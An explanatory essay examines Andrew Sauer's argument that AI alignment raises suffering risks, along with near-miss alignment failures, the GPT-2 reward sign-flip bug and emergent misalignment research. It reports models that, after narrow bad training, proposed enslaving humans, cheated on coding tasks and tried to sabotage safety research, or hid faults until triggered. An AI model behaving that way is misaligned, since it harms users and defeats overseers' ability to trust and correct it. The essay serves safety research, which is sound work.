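# Andrew Sauer's "The case against AI alignment" and near-miss suffering risks

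## What did Andrew Sauer argue in "The case against AI alignment"?

Andrew Sauer posted the essay "The case against AI alignment" on 24 December 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or controllers intend. Many people on the forum see it as the best protection against an AI that wipes out humanity, but Sauer argued that nobody should be developing it. Sauer argued that an unaligned AI will kill people because it has no interest in them, while an AI that does take an interest in people could keep them alive and make them suffer for longer and more intensely than anything in history. Sauer concluded that "Clippy is the least horrible plausible future" and promised to oppose any measure that would make advanced AI more likely to share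 "somebody's values, or any human-adjacent values".

Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a powerful AI with a goal unrelated to people. In Brian Tomasik's version on the website Reducing Suffering, the machine tries to maximize the expected number of paperclips in the universe. It kills people because their bodies contain atoms it can use, not out of malice.

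By April 2026 the essay had 110 comments and 128 points from readers' votes, according to LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* page. The page also lists a March 2025 rebuttal titled "The case against 'The case against AI alignment'".

### What Sauer grants

Sauer questions whether it would be morally good for alignment researchers to succeed, even if they are right about the risks. Sauer accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least the general ability of a person, will arrive within a few decades, that aligning it is hard, and that an unaligned AGI would probably end all life on Earth. Other critics of alignment research usually dispute its forecasts. Some hold that AI will never surpass human ability, some that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right by itself, and some that the danger is too distant to work on now.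 Sauer lists these objections and sets them aside.

Sauer calls an AI "aligned" if it faithfully carries out what some person or group wants, whatever that is. Some writers reserve the word for an AI whose goals are good for everyone, so they would call an AI that torments people a failure of alignment. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it leaves open whether the techniques researchers are working on would work as well for cruel people as for kind ones. Sauer assumes that they would.

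The danger Sauer fears is a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define this as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale because the future might hold so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 of them, so even if only a small fraction lived wretched lives, their suffering would outweigh that of every atrocity and natural disaster on record.

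### The argument step by step

Sauer does not number any premises. Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Powerful AI is coming, and if nobody aligns it, it will kill everyone. This is an empirical forecast, which Sauer takes over from the forum without arguing for it. It narrows the options: if AI arrives regardless, people can only choose between kinds of AI.

2. An indifferent AI has no reason to keep people alive, while an aligned or partly aligned one may have. This is also an empirical claim, and Sauer gives a ground for it. The nightmare scenarios have a common thread, an AI aligned at least in part to "some interest of human origin". Suffering needs a living victim, and a machine that only wants paperclips has no use for victims.

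3. Mind uploading would remove the bodily limits on suffering. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it runs as software. A body gives out under enough harm, so a torturer who wants to continue has to hold back. Software need not die. Whoever ran it could edit the mind so that it never got used to pain, or create new minds by the trillion for the purpose. The claim is empirical and doubly conditional: the technology has to work, and uploaded minds have to be capable of feeling. Sauer takes both for granted, though a commenter disputed the second.

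4. Most people have someone whose suffering they want, excuse or ignore. This is an empirical claim about human psychology, and Sauer makes it largely by rhetorical question. How many people have told another to burn in hell and meant it? What society has gone without an underclass? There are eight such questions in two paragraphs, and no survey, experiment or historical study to answer them.

5. Extrapolating people's values would keep those wishes. Sauer has in mind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. That cruelty would survive the process is a prediction about a procedure that nobody has ever run, and it too rests mainly on a rhetorical question.

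6. Value lock-in would make the result permanent. Lock-in is the lasting imposition of one set of values on the future, here by an AI that goes on serving its controller's wishes indefinitely. Sauer gives this forecast half a sentence, and puts the end of the suffering at the point where the stars burn out.

7. Extinction is the lesser evil. This is the moral premise. Sauer defends it by pointing out that a paperclip maximizer leaves nobody behind to suffer, and that the people it kills would have died within a century anyway.

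If all seven hold, making alignment more likely makes the worst futures more likely, and a person who wants to avoid them should oppose alignment. Sauer thinks the best reply is that an unaligned AI might also find it useful to run processes that suffer, but doubts that it would. The possibility matters because an AI could cause both extinction and mass suffering. One example on the LessWrong page is an AI that wipes out humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

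Sauer's premise about human cruelty combines attitudes of very different strength: wanting an enemy to suffer, finding excuses for a prison system, and never thinking about farm animals. Only one of these needs to be true of a given controller, so the premise is easy to satisfy. Sauer remarks in passing that indifference to animals alone would include most people alive. But an AI that serves an indifferent owner has no instruction to produce suffering. It would allow suffering where that was convenient. The total could still be terrible, but this is very different from a powerful intelligence setting out to maximise torment. The essay relies on indifference to support its premise, but its most frightening scenarios involve a desire to make others suffer.

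### Would extrapolation keep the cruelty?

Sauer uses the term coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed it as what a superintelligent AI should consult instead of people's spoken requests. He begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. The full version also supposes that people think faster, grow up "farther together" and become more the people they wished they were.

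Yudkowsky then applies the idea to hatred. In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts others and needs to be stopped. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that this is an excuse and that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to be free of it one day. If the AI extrapolates Fred in line with that hope, he rejects the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

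The procedure, as Yudkowsky described it, is therefore meant to filter out much of what Sauer expects it to preserve, but it relies on Fred's own wish to be better. A man who had examined his hatred and approved of it, or who sincerely believed that sinners deserve eternal punishment, might still want others to suffer, unless more knowledge changed his mind. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. He supposed that only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice. Ordinary selfishness would stop the rest from voting themselves into hell, but they might vote for a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He called this "a real possibility". He refused to rule it out by writing a bill of rights into the AI, since the programmers would then be imposing their will on everyone else. Instead, he relied on people who could decline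 to start the machine, perhaps after a "Last Judge" had looked at the outcome.

Another difference is that Yudkowsky's proposal covers all of humankind, while Sauer writes of the CEV of "the controller", or of some powerful group that has aligned an AI to itself. The people a tyrant hates would have a say in Yudkowsky's version but not under a single controller. Excluding them makes cruelty more likely, which supports Sauer's argument, but he is then no longer criticising Yudkowsky's proposal. The trillions of new digital beings in Sauer's scenario would have no say in either case, because they do not exist yet.

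### Is extinction the lesser evil?

The idea that some lives are worse than death is fairly common. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or needing a feeding tube to live, as worse than dying. They also point to countries where people choose voluntary euthanasia. Whether a whole civilisation can be worse than nothing is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how one adds up the lives.

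Sotala and Gloor distinguish three cases. In the first, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, while most people live well. In the second, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones for a time, and in the third, they do so over the entire future. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering on the same scale, would want to avoid all three but might accept either of the first two if it allowed a much larger number of good lives. People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not accept either.

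Sauer's essay describes a hated outgroup, an underclass, and trillions of minds created to be hurt, but it leaves out how everyone else is living. The judgement that extinction is better hardly needs defending in the case of the trillions. For a persecuted minority within a flourishing civilisation, that judgement depends on the unstated premise that the suffering of some outweighs the good lives of the rest. Sauer also remarks that a paperclip maximizer's victims would have died within a century anyway, but this covers only people alive at the time. It leaves out the generations who would otherwise have followed, and many of Sauer's readers want to prevent extinction mainly for their sake.

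Sauer gives no probabilities, except to call s-risk scenarios "all but guaranteed" once people control such an AI. The argument could work with a much weaker claim, because even a modest chance of bad enough suffering might outweigh certain extinction. But that requires giving extreme suffering far more moral weight than extinction, and Sauer argues for this weighting mainly by emphasizing how dreadful extreme suffering is.

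### An AI that serves bad ends, and a near miss

Nearly everything above concerns cases where alignment works and the AI does what the people controlling it want, but those people want something cruel or do not mind it. Sauer writes of alignment techniques "in the wrong hands" and of an AI that does to people whatever "its masters wish".

Sauer's wording also allows for another possibility. The essay twice uses the phrase "aligned, or partially aligned", and its closing promise extends to "human-adjacent values". An AI with partly human values might be what Reducing Suffering calls a near miss, an attempt at alignment that gets human values mostly right but slightly wrong, with disastrous results. In that case, the controllers may be entirely well-intentioned, and the harm comes from the difference between what they meant and what the AI pursues. Sauer doesn't explain how such an error would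 happen or give a worked example. Even so, one commenter summarised the whole essay as a case against failed alignment, with an AI that stretches people's faces into permanent smiles. Another took it to describe a world that has solved the technical problem and then uses the solution badly, which is much closer to the text.

Thane Ruthenis (2022), in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, posted on LessWrong the day after Sauer's essay, dismisses the danger of building a hell by accident but not the danger of people building one on purpose. Ruthenis treats alignment as writing preferences into an AI bit by bit. Describing a perfect world would take many thousands of bits, and describing a hell would take about as many, since it is the same description with the sign reversed. If the available tools are too crude to specify the perfect world, they are probably too crude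 to specify the hell, and the AI ends up with some random goal and kills everyone quickly. Building a hell by accident therefore requires a very narrow range of competence, and Ruthenis considers it "vanishingly unlikely". But Ruthenis is about as pessimistic as Sauer about what people would do on purpose with tools that worked. Ruthenis thinks most people, if forced to write down their preferences for the far future, would produce something "worse than annihilation".

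The bit-counting argument applies to an AI that aims at suffering, and less to one that causes suffering as a by-product of a botched attempt at something good. Still, it shows that estimating the likelihood of a near miss takes different evidence from estimating the likelihood that an obedient AI will serve bad ends. The first depends on how engineers specify and train goals, which mistakes they make and whether their tests catch them. The second depends on who gains control of the AI, what they want and who can restrain them, which are matters for history, psychology and political science. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* similarly has a category for malevolent or retributive agents who gain control of powerful technology, and mentions near misses separately, as something that research into AI design could make less likely.

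Tomasik thinks that values drifting between human generations are somewhat less dangerous than an AI whose values are slightly off, because human brains are similar and basic instincts probably prevent the worst outcomes. He finds it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as is physically possible. An AI with a garbled goal would lack those instincts. If he is right, a cruel person controlling an AI could be a more likely danger than a near miss, but a less extreme one.

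Better alignment research pushes the two risks in opposite directions. A flawless technique would eliminate near misses, but it would also give a cruel controller exactly what he asked for.

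## How could a small error in alignment be worse than a large one?

Two commenters on Sauer's essay worried more about botched alignment than about an AI with cruel owners. One imagined an AI that stretches people's faces into permanent smiles, and thought this would be worse than an AI that takes people apart and fills the universe with smiley faces. The other shared Sauer's worry "to an extent" but feared "partial but botched alignment" more, partly because they hoped that whoever ended up in control would be reasonable, though they admitted this hope was flimsy.

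In the smiling example, the worse AI has the goal closer to what its makers wanted. Its goal refers to living people, so it has a reason to keep them alive.

### Tomasik's two cases

Brian Tomasik illustrates the idea with two cases on Reducing Suffering. In one, SignFlip, an AI holds a perfect copy of human values as a utility function V, which scores every possible outcome, with better outcomes scoring higher. Its makers tell it to maximise V, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory and it maximises −V instead. This is the same as minimising V, so the result is by definition the worst outcome the AI can reach. The accuracy of the copy makes this case worse, because reversing the sign of a garbled copy might produce an outcome that is only strange. If campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI would make insects suffer too.

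Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams could each specify V and compare results. But people do make slips that reverse their meaning. In 2016 Charles Delavan, who worked in IT for Hillary Clinton's campaign, meant to call a phishing email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Tomasik points out that a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

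In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. It tries to, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or other mental illness. Each mind suffers far less than it would in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, but there are a great many of them. A paperclip maximizer would not have tried to fill the universe with happy creatures in the first place.

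Caring about more kinds of creature can also backfire. By Tomasik's admittedly crude estimate, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person, since a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person should then expect a universe of miserable cows to be worse than a universe of miserable people.

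The safest values to give an AI depend on which error one expects. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would not ask an AI to fill the universe with minds, so they would avoid the error in which it creates those minds but misconfigures them. If the error instead flips the sign of the AI's goal, so that it pursues the outcome its intended values rank last, negative utilitarian values are no safer than classical utilitarian ones, because both rank the same outcome last.

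### The one-in-a-million calculation and the curve

Reversing the sign of an AI's goal does much more harm for some goals than for others. The universe holds very few paperclips compared with the number it could hold, so someone who wants more of them loses almost nothing if an AI starts minimising them. People want less suffering, which is also rare compared with what is possible. Eliminating it would therefore be a small change compared with the increase an AI could cause if its goal were reversed.

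As an illustration, Tomasik supposes that the future could contain at most S suffering and will by default contain one-millionth of that. Preventing all of this default suffering would reduce the total by only 10^-6 × S. If spreading concern for suffering leads to SignFlip with probability p, it adds about p × S of suffering in expectation. This expected harm exceeds the largest possible benefit if p is greater than one in a million.

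The threshold is higher for milder errors. A near miss that produced a thousandth of S would need a probability above one in a thousand to outweigh the same benefit, so we can learn little about MisconfiguredMinds from the calculation without some estimate of how bad it would be. The default level of suffering is also a made-up figure. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering does good, at least among people who can research such puzzles. He is less sure about trying to write that concern into an AI.

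Tomasik also draws a curve modelled on the Laffer curve in economics, which shows zero tax revenue at tax rates of both 0% and 100%. His curve plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research. The risk is about zero with no research, because AI then has goals unrelated to people, and zero with perfect research, because the AI has the right goals. It peaks somewhere in between. A little more research makes near misses more likely before the peak and less likely after it. Tomasik doesn't say where the peak is or how high it is, and the curve leaves out every other source of suffering.

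### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky (2017) turned this worry into a design rule. An AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to a hyperexistential risk, which he defines as an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that explicitly represents V breaks this rule, because one small change would make it maximise −V. It is also open to extortion, because a hostile party can use V to identify the worst possible outcome and threaten to cause it.

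In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that even if every machine is close to a faulty version of itself, designers have room to stay well clear of fates worse than death, because these are a much smaller target than extinction. His example of a faulty version is a calculator that answers −34 when adding 17 and 17. Its design is close to that of a working calculator, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. He thinks that may be the best anyone can do about extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it.

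Designers could try to guard against a sign flip by adding a decoy term W to the AI's utility function V, so that U = V + W. W makes something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it, count as the worst possible event. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

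Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail because nobody would have a reason to write that string if W didn't single it out. An AI that can design its own successor would therefore see that the best way to prevent the string from being written is to give the successor V but not W. A second version of the patch replaces the string with a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, so deleting W would no longer prevent it. Designers would then have to weight W carefully, or the AI would neglect V in order to stop the event.

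One commenter on LessWrong noted that if V comes from a separate component, an error there could produce −V + W, and the decoy would give no protection. Another proposed scaling V to run from 0 to 1 and having the AI maximise X × V, where X is some trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that minimises this product by mistake sets X to −1 and still aims for the best world. This works for a reversed sign, but if someone recorded the preference data upside down, so that V became 1 − V, the AI would aim for the worst world.

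Yudkowsky prefers that early systems not represent human values in full. An AI that performs limited tasks and avoids side effects its operators haven't approved doesn't need to rank fates worse than death, so flipping the sign of its objective would not point it towards one. He suggests that people labelling examples for such an AI use a single label for death and everything worse.

Two readers on Arbital saw problems with this. One pointed out that an AI that lumps death together with worse fates has no reason to prefer death when those are the only options, and would not help a severely ill person who begs to die. The other asked how a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since both come from comparing one state with another. I find no answer to the second objection in Yudkowsky's text. It applies directly to language models, which developers often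 train on human comparisons.

### OpenAI's sign-flip bug

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a small sign flip that really happened. They were training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the best. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, however cheerful its tone. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

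R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. On average, training maximises r − β·KL, where β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty keeps the text readable. When the researchers removed it in a related test, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

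One night a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI never published the faulty code, but the pseudonymous Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, suggests that one inverted piece of code affected both the penalty and the total. The first inversion turns r − β·KL into r + β·KL. The second reverses the whole expression to −r − β·KL, which restores the penalty but leaves the reward reversed.

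| Training maximises | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| r − β·KL (intended) | Fluent, and of the kind labellers liked |
| −r + β·KL (whole objective reversed) | Gibberish, because moving away from normal language earns reward |
| −r − β·KL (the bug) | Fluent, and of the kind labellers disliked |

Under the intended objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β), where ρ(y|x) is the probability the original GPT-2 gave it. The bug changes this to ρ(y|x) × e^(−r/β). Because ρ is still a factor, text that the original GPT-2 would hardly ever write remains unlikely.

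The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop a production line.

The bug supports Yudkowsky's point about labels, since the instruction to mark down explicit content led the reversed system to produce it. But the output was the worst only on the reward model's learned scale, and GPT-2 could only write text.

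### How likely is a catastrophic sign flip?

A LessWrong user asked whether the bug meant that such a catastrophe was less far-fetched than people had assumed. One commenter first estimated the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 during the discussion. The user who asked thought even that risk was far too high for something so bad.

The commenter who replied in most detail put the chance below one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. This commenter had reversed objectives by mistake many times, and the system had usually failed to learn. If it did learn, it would misbehave while it was still too weak to resist, and its developers would turn it off, as OpenAI did. The commenter would have given a lower figure but distrusted very small probabilities. Another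 commenter argued that everything in the AI except the reversed sign would have to be nearly perfect, because a reversed AI with a poor description of human values would just use people as raw material.

Others were less reassured. One pointed out that the bug had already happened at a major AI company, and thought greater care in future would lower the odds only about tenfold. Another argued that disasters happen when several safeguards fail together, and that people introduce errors when they update systems already in use. Computing time is expensive, so companies have a reason to keep training runs going overnight.

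The two estimates seem to fall on either side of Tomasik's one-in-a-million threshold, but they measure different things. The lower estimate is about extinction and assumes that the sign has already flipped. To get the probability of Tomasik's SignFlip, you would also have to multiply it by the chance of the flip and the chance that the AI had human values almost exactly right. The higher estimate is one person's overall impression.

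The sceptics have the better argument about an error this easy to notice, but their assumption that the AI starts out knowing nothing is weak. GPT-2 had learned to write from millions of web pages before anyone trained it with rewards, and developers still train language models in that order. A more capable model could therefore already have most of its abilities when it starts pursuing a reversed goal.

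### Does a hell take as many bits as a utopia?

If Thane Ruthenis's bit-counting argument in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* is right, even that is unlikely. A hell is a utopia with the sign reversed, so tools too crude to specify a utopia are probably too crude to specify a hell. Ruthenis places alignment tools on a scale from current training, which in effect picks an AI's preferences at random, to perfect tools for reading and editing a model, which would let developers specify those preferences with as many bits of information as they liked.

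Yudkowsky's worry rests on the same fact. Once developers have specified the thousands of bits in V, specifying −V takes only one more. Counting bits therefore suggests that SignFlip is unlikely at a laboratory with crude tools, but gives little reason to think so at one close to success. MisconfiguredMinds takes fewer bits than either V or −V, since it requires only enough to give the AI a goal of creating minds, and too few for it to create them well.

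A commenter under Ruthenis's post disputed that developers must supply the bits themselves, because models that learn from text written by people may absorb human values from it. This is known as alignment by default. The commenter added that developers might then be unable to point such models at arbitrary goals. Ruthenis conceded that the post should have mentioned this, but noted that even the essay that introduced the idea gave it only about a 10% chance.

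If the commenter is right about what models absorb, good behaviour becomes easier to obtain, but bad behaviour might too. A model that has learned what people value has also been trained on a great deal of writing about villains. Training would only have to select a character the model can already portray, which takes far fewer bits than describing one from scratch.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow bad task, bear directly on this question. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about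 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares three versions of models from four families: the original, one trained on insecure code, and one given the same training on secure code. The researchers asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four families. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier work had produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that a common training method allows, was enough to produce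 it.

These results count against the idea that training gives a model random preferences. A model with random preferences would not answer questions about power by recommending the enslavement of humans. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that the model probably changes the character it is playing. Its training text contains many people who are bad in general, and hardly any who are bad only when writing Python. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict how well aligned its individual answers would be afterwards, which also suggests that the behaviour draws on what the model has already learned.

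None of this amounts to a SignFlip, because a model that gives villainous answers a fifth of the time isn't optimising to minimise human values. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions were still acceptable, and Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as uneven across questions. Evans also stresses that an AI can be misaligned in many ways, including the indifference of a paperclip maximiser.

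Betley's team chose bad training data on purpose, whereas a near miss starts with good intentions. Two other experiments that Evans described to Qureshi are closer to a near miss. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about tastes and biography that together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model took on Hitler's name and politics. A filter that checked each fact separately would have found nothing wrong. At Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research. Ruthenis may still be right that an accidental suffering-maximiser is very unlikely, but developers can accidentally produce recognisably human malice with tools far too crude to specify a utopia.

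### Where is today's training on Tomasik's curve?

Researchers cannot locate the peak, because they have no measure of near-miss risk and no agreed scale for progress in alignment. Today's training is clearly past the zero on the left, because developers start with human writing and then train models towards human preferences. It is still well short of the zero on the right. Evans regards current chatbots as a success for alignment methods, but thinks those methods are nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. He notes that with a billion users a month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect many people.

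Evidence on how alignment training generalises doesn't show which way the slope runs. Evans expects that training a misaligned model on a narrow set of ethical behaviours would also improve its behaviour elsewhere, which would help developers move down the right-hand side. But developers want the model to have a very particular character. He says that Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave runs to 100 pages, and that almost any departure from it could count as misalignment.

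Some remedies also hide the problem. Evans's team trained a model on recipes for poisonous seafood dishes mixed into a larger set of normal recipes. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. Further training on good examples likewise produced models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A laboratory that relied on those tests could believe it was past the peak while its models still had the fault.

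## Would people who controlled an aligned AI use it to cause suffering?

Commenters on Sauer's essay criticized its view of human nature most strongly. The most detailed reply came from a commenter called Mauricio, who thought Sauer had shown that people tolerate some suffering, but had written as if people wanted extreme torture.

In response to Sauer's rhetorical questions, Mauricio argued that people who defend a harsh punishment as "justice" are defending some suffering, but not the worst torture a machine could devise. He said that societies that oppressed an underclass weren't endorsing extreme torture either. Sauer had also asked how many ordinary people became the worst kind of sadist under the slightest excuse. Mauricio replied that the atrocities he could think of involved serious suffering under fairly strong social pressure, rather than maximal cruelty on a slight pretext.

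Mauricio also objected that many people hate torture and work together to stop it. Most states outlaw it, and over the past few centuries they have increasingly punished cruelty to children, animals, prisoners and the mentally ill. Mauricio thinks the cruellest acts today are small in scale and committed by people with little power, while powerful actors mostly try to prevent them. People also support the bans because they might otherwise become victims themselves. Better monitoring, perhaps built into AI chips, would make the bans easier to enforce. The few companies that lead AI development also already restrict what users can do with their models.

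The point about Sauer's examples seems right. The point about prevention is weaker in the case Sauer fears most, because all these restraints depend on people the torturer doesn't control. A person who alone commanded a superintelligent AI would answer to no court and have no fear of becoming a victim. Mauricio's optimism fits a world where many people and institutions share control of AI.

Defenders of the essay replied that atrocities don't need many sadists. One commenter described slave owners who sexually abused the people they owned as opportunists who got away with it because the rest of society didn't care. The same commenter doubted that anyone has values independent of social pressure. Sauer added that very few people even ask their leaders to care about everyone's suffering. But these replies are about apathy, which gives someone who controls an AI little reason to ask it for torment.

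### What does "aligned" mean?

Some of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". One commenter told Sauer that the essay described a world where nobody had solved alignment. This commenter defined a solution as a utility function that "reliably points away from hell, no matter who runs it". It would be a procedure for bargaining fairly among everyone that armies and governments could check for themselves. Another commenter replied that alignment only means fitting an AI to the values of some person or group, so if those values include a hell for bad people, or just a meat industry with real animals, the AI will provide it.

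Sauer uses the word as the second commenter does. But even on the first commenter's definition, somebody has to choose to build the fair bargainer. In *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, Thane Ruthenis argues that any method for pointing an AI at universal flourishing would also let its owners point it at anything else. If that's right, solving the technical problem doesn't settle what the AI will be aimed at.

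### Who would choose the AI's goals?

Ruthenis expects that if researchers succeed in aligning AI, one person or group will decide the future of the universe, and distrusts nearly every candidate. Ruthenis thinks governments would use the AI to enforce their own superiority, and even today's "good guys" might do something monstrous to billionaires or rapists. Humane people might still leave animals, uploaded minds or aliens out of their moral concern.

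Ruthenis thought postponing the decision wouldn't help much. Some researchers have suggested using a limited AI to halt dangerous AI research worldwide while humanity works out what it values. Ruthenis argued that an AI that can't build a utopia can't tell one from a hell, so it wouldn't stop people from choosing a hell. Ruthenis put the risk of a permanent dystopia under this plan at 90% or more.

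Even so, Ruthenis rejects aiming for extinction and thinks people can get the politics right. Ruthenis would prefer the decisions to be made by a small group of altruistic people with a good grasp of philosophy, probably from LessWrong itself. Ruthenis admits that this sounds like a supervillain's plan, but argues that power itself doesn't corrupt people. Instead, climbing to power and holding on to it both reward ruthlessness. A group that gained power by writing an AI's goals, and never had to defend its position, would escape both pressures.

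One commenter replied that people evolved to believe sincerely, until they have power, that they wouldn't abuse it. Another thought the real task was to prevent anyone from ever having total control. Both make a good point, because any group could use Ruthenis's reasoning to justify trusting itself. Ruthenis concedes that power-seekers could take over the LessWrong community too.

As of late 2026, the companies that develop the leading models choose which values to train into them and also train them to defer to people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, notes in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) that this deference gives Claude and ChatGPT a decent chance of handing the future back to some human. That person's values would then matter more than the model's own.

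### Would a dictator become kinder on reflection?

Habryka wrote the essay quickly in April 2026 and hoped somebody would make a better case later. He imagines Putin with no rivals to fear, access to any fact he wants and the ability to make himself wiser. Habryka doubts that this Putin would do terrible things with the universe, though many people assume he would, and gives several reasons.

- Much of a dictator's cruelty is a way of staying in office. A ruler who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would personally like to do. With a loyal AI, he could stop.
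- Reaching the top of an autocracy mostly takes competence. Habryka puts Putin at about the 90th percentile of evil, well short of the extreme.
- Dictators have friends, people they love and an ordinary sense of beauty. Most would want a future full of flourishing beings who are recognisably human.
- A callous ruler wouldn't fill the universe with suffering by accident. The ideal cow for producing meat is a pile of fat and muscle cells that feels nothing, and Habryka expects the same of anything an AI optimises for a narrow purpose. If some useful process did suffer, a minuscule amount of concern would be enough to route around it.
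- A ruler who hated a man called Bob might torment him forever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies. To outweigh the good in the rest of the universe, he would have to create huge numbers of new victims, which takes a much stranger motive.

Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would turn out acceptable compared with an empty universe, or with what a current language model would want if left to itself. He would still rather see his own values extrapolated than Putin's.

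Ruthenis disagreed in the comments under Habryka's essay, arguing that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, and that some want an outgroup to exist so that they can be cruel to it. A religious zealot might still want a hell after learning that there is no God, because he had come to believe that a just world must include one. Ruthenis also questioned how much good Habryka should expect. A selfish ruler might not bother to populate other galaxies and might keep only a small bubble of people at his mercy, in which case the terror would be about as extensive as the flourishing. Ruthenis rated Putin with AGI as worse than extinction. Habryka answered that almost everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, so their descendants would fill the cosmos in time.

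Another commenter described hatred as a compulsion that no amount of suffering satisfies. In this account, someone who hates Bob would see that letting go of the hatred would spare him pain, and so would reflect only in ways that preserved it. Habryka thought this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse if they thought it over. He may be right about most people, but someone who refuses to examine the loop would have no chance to reject it.

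One commenter pointed out a gap in the cow argument. Habryka expects an optimised slave or admirer to have no feelings, because the ruler has no use for their inner life, but he expects the happy citizens to keep their feelings. A ruler who was content with unfeeling admirers might be content with unfeeling citizens too. That would make the future worthless rather than hellish, so it weakens Habryka's case against extinction but adds little to Sauer's case against alignment.

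Habryka also doubted that people with no concern for anybody exist, since most biological traits lie on a spectrum. Steven Byrnes, another commenter under Sauer's essay, pointed out that this spectrum runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's pain. Habryka's point therefore doesn't rule out people who enjoy others' pain.

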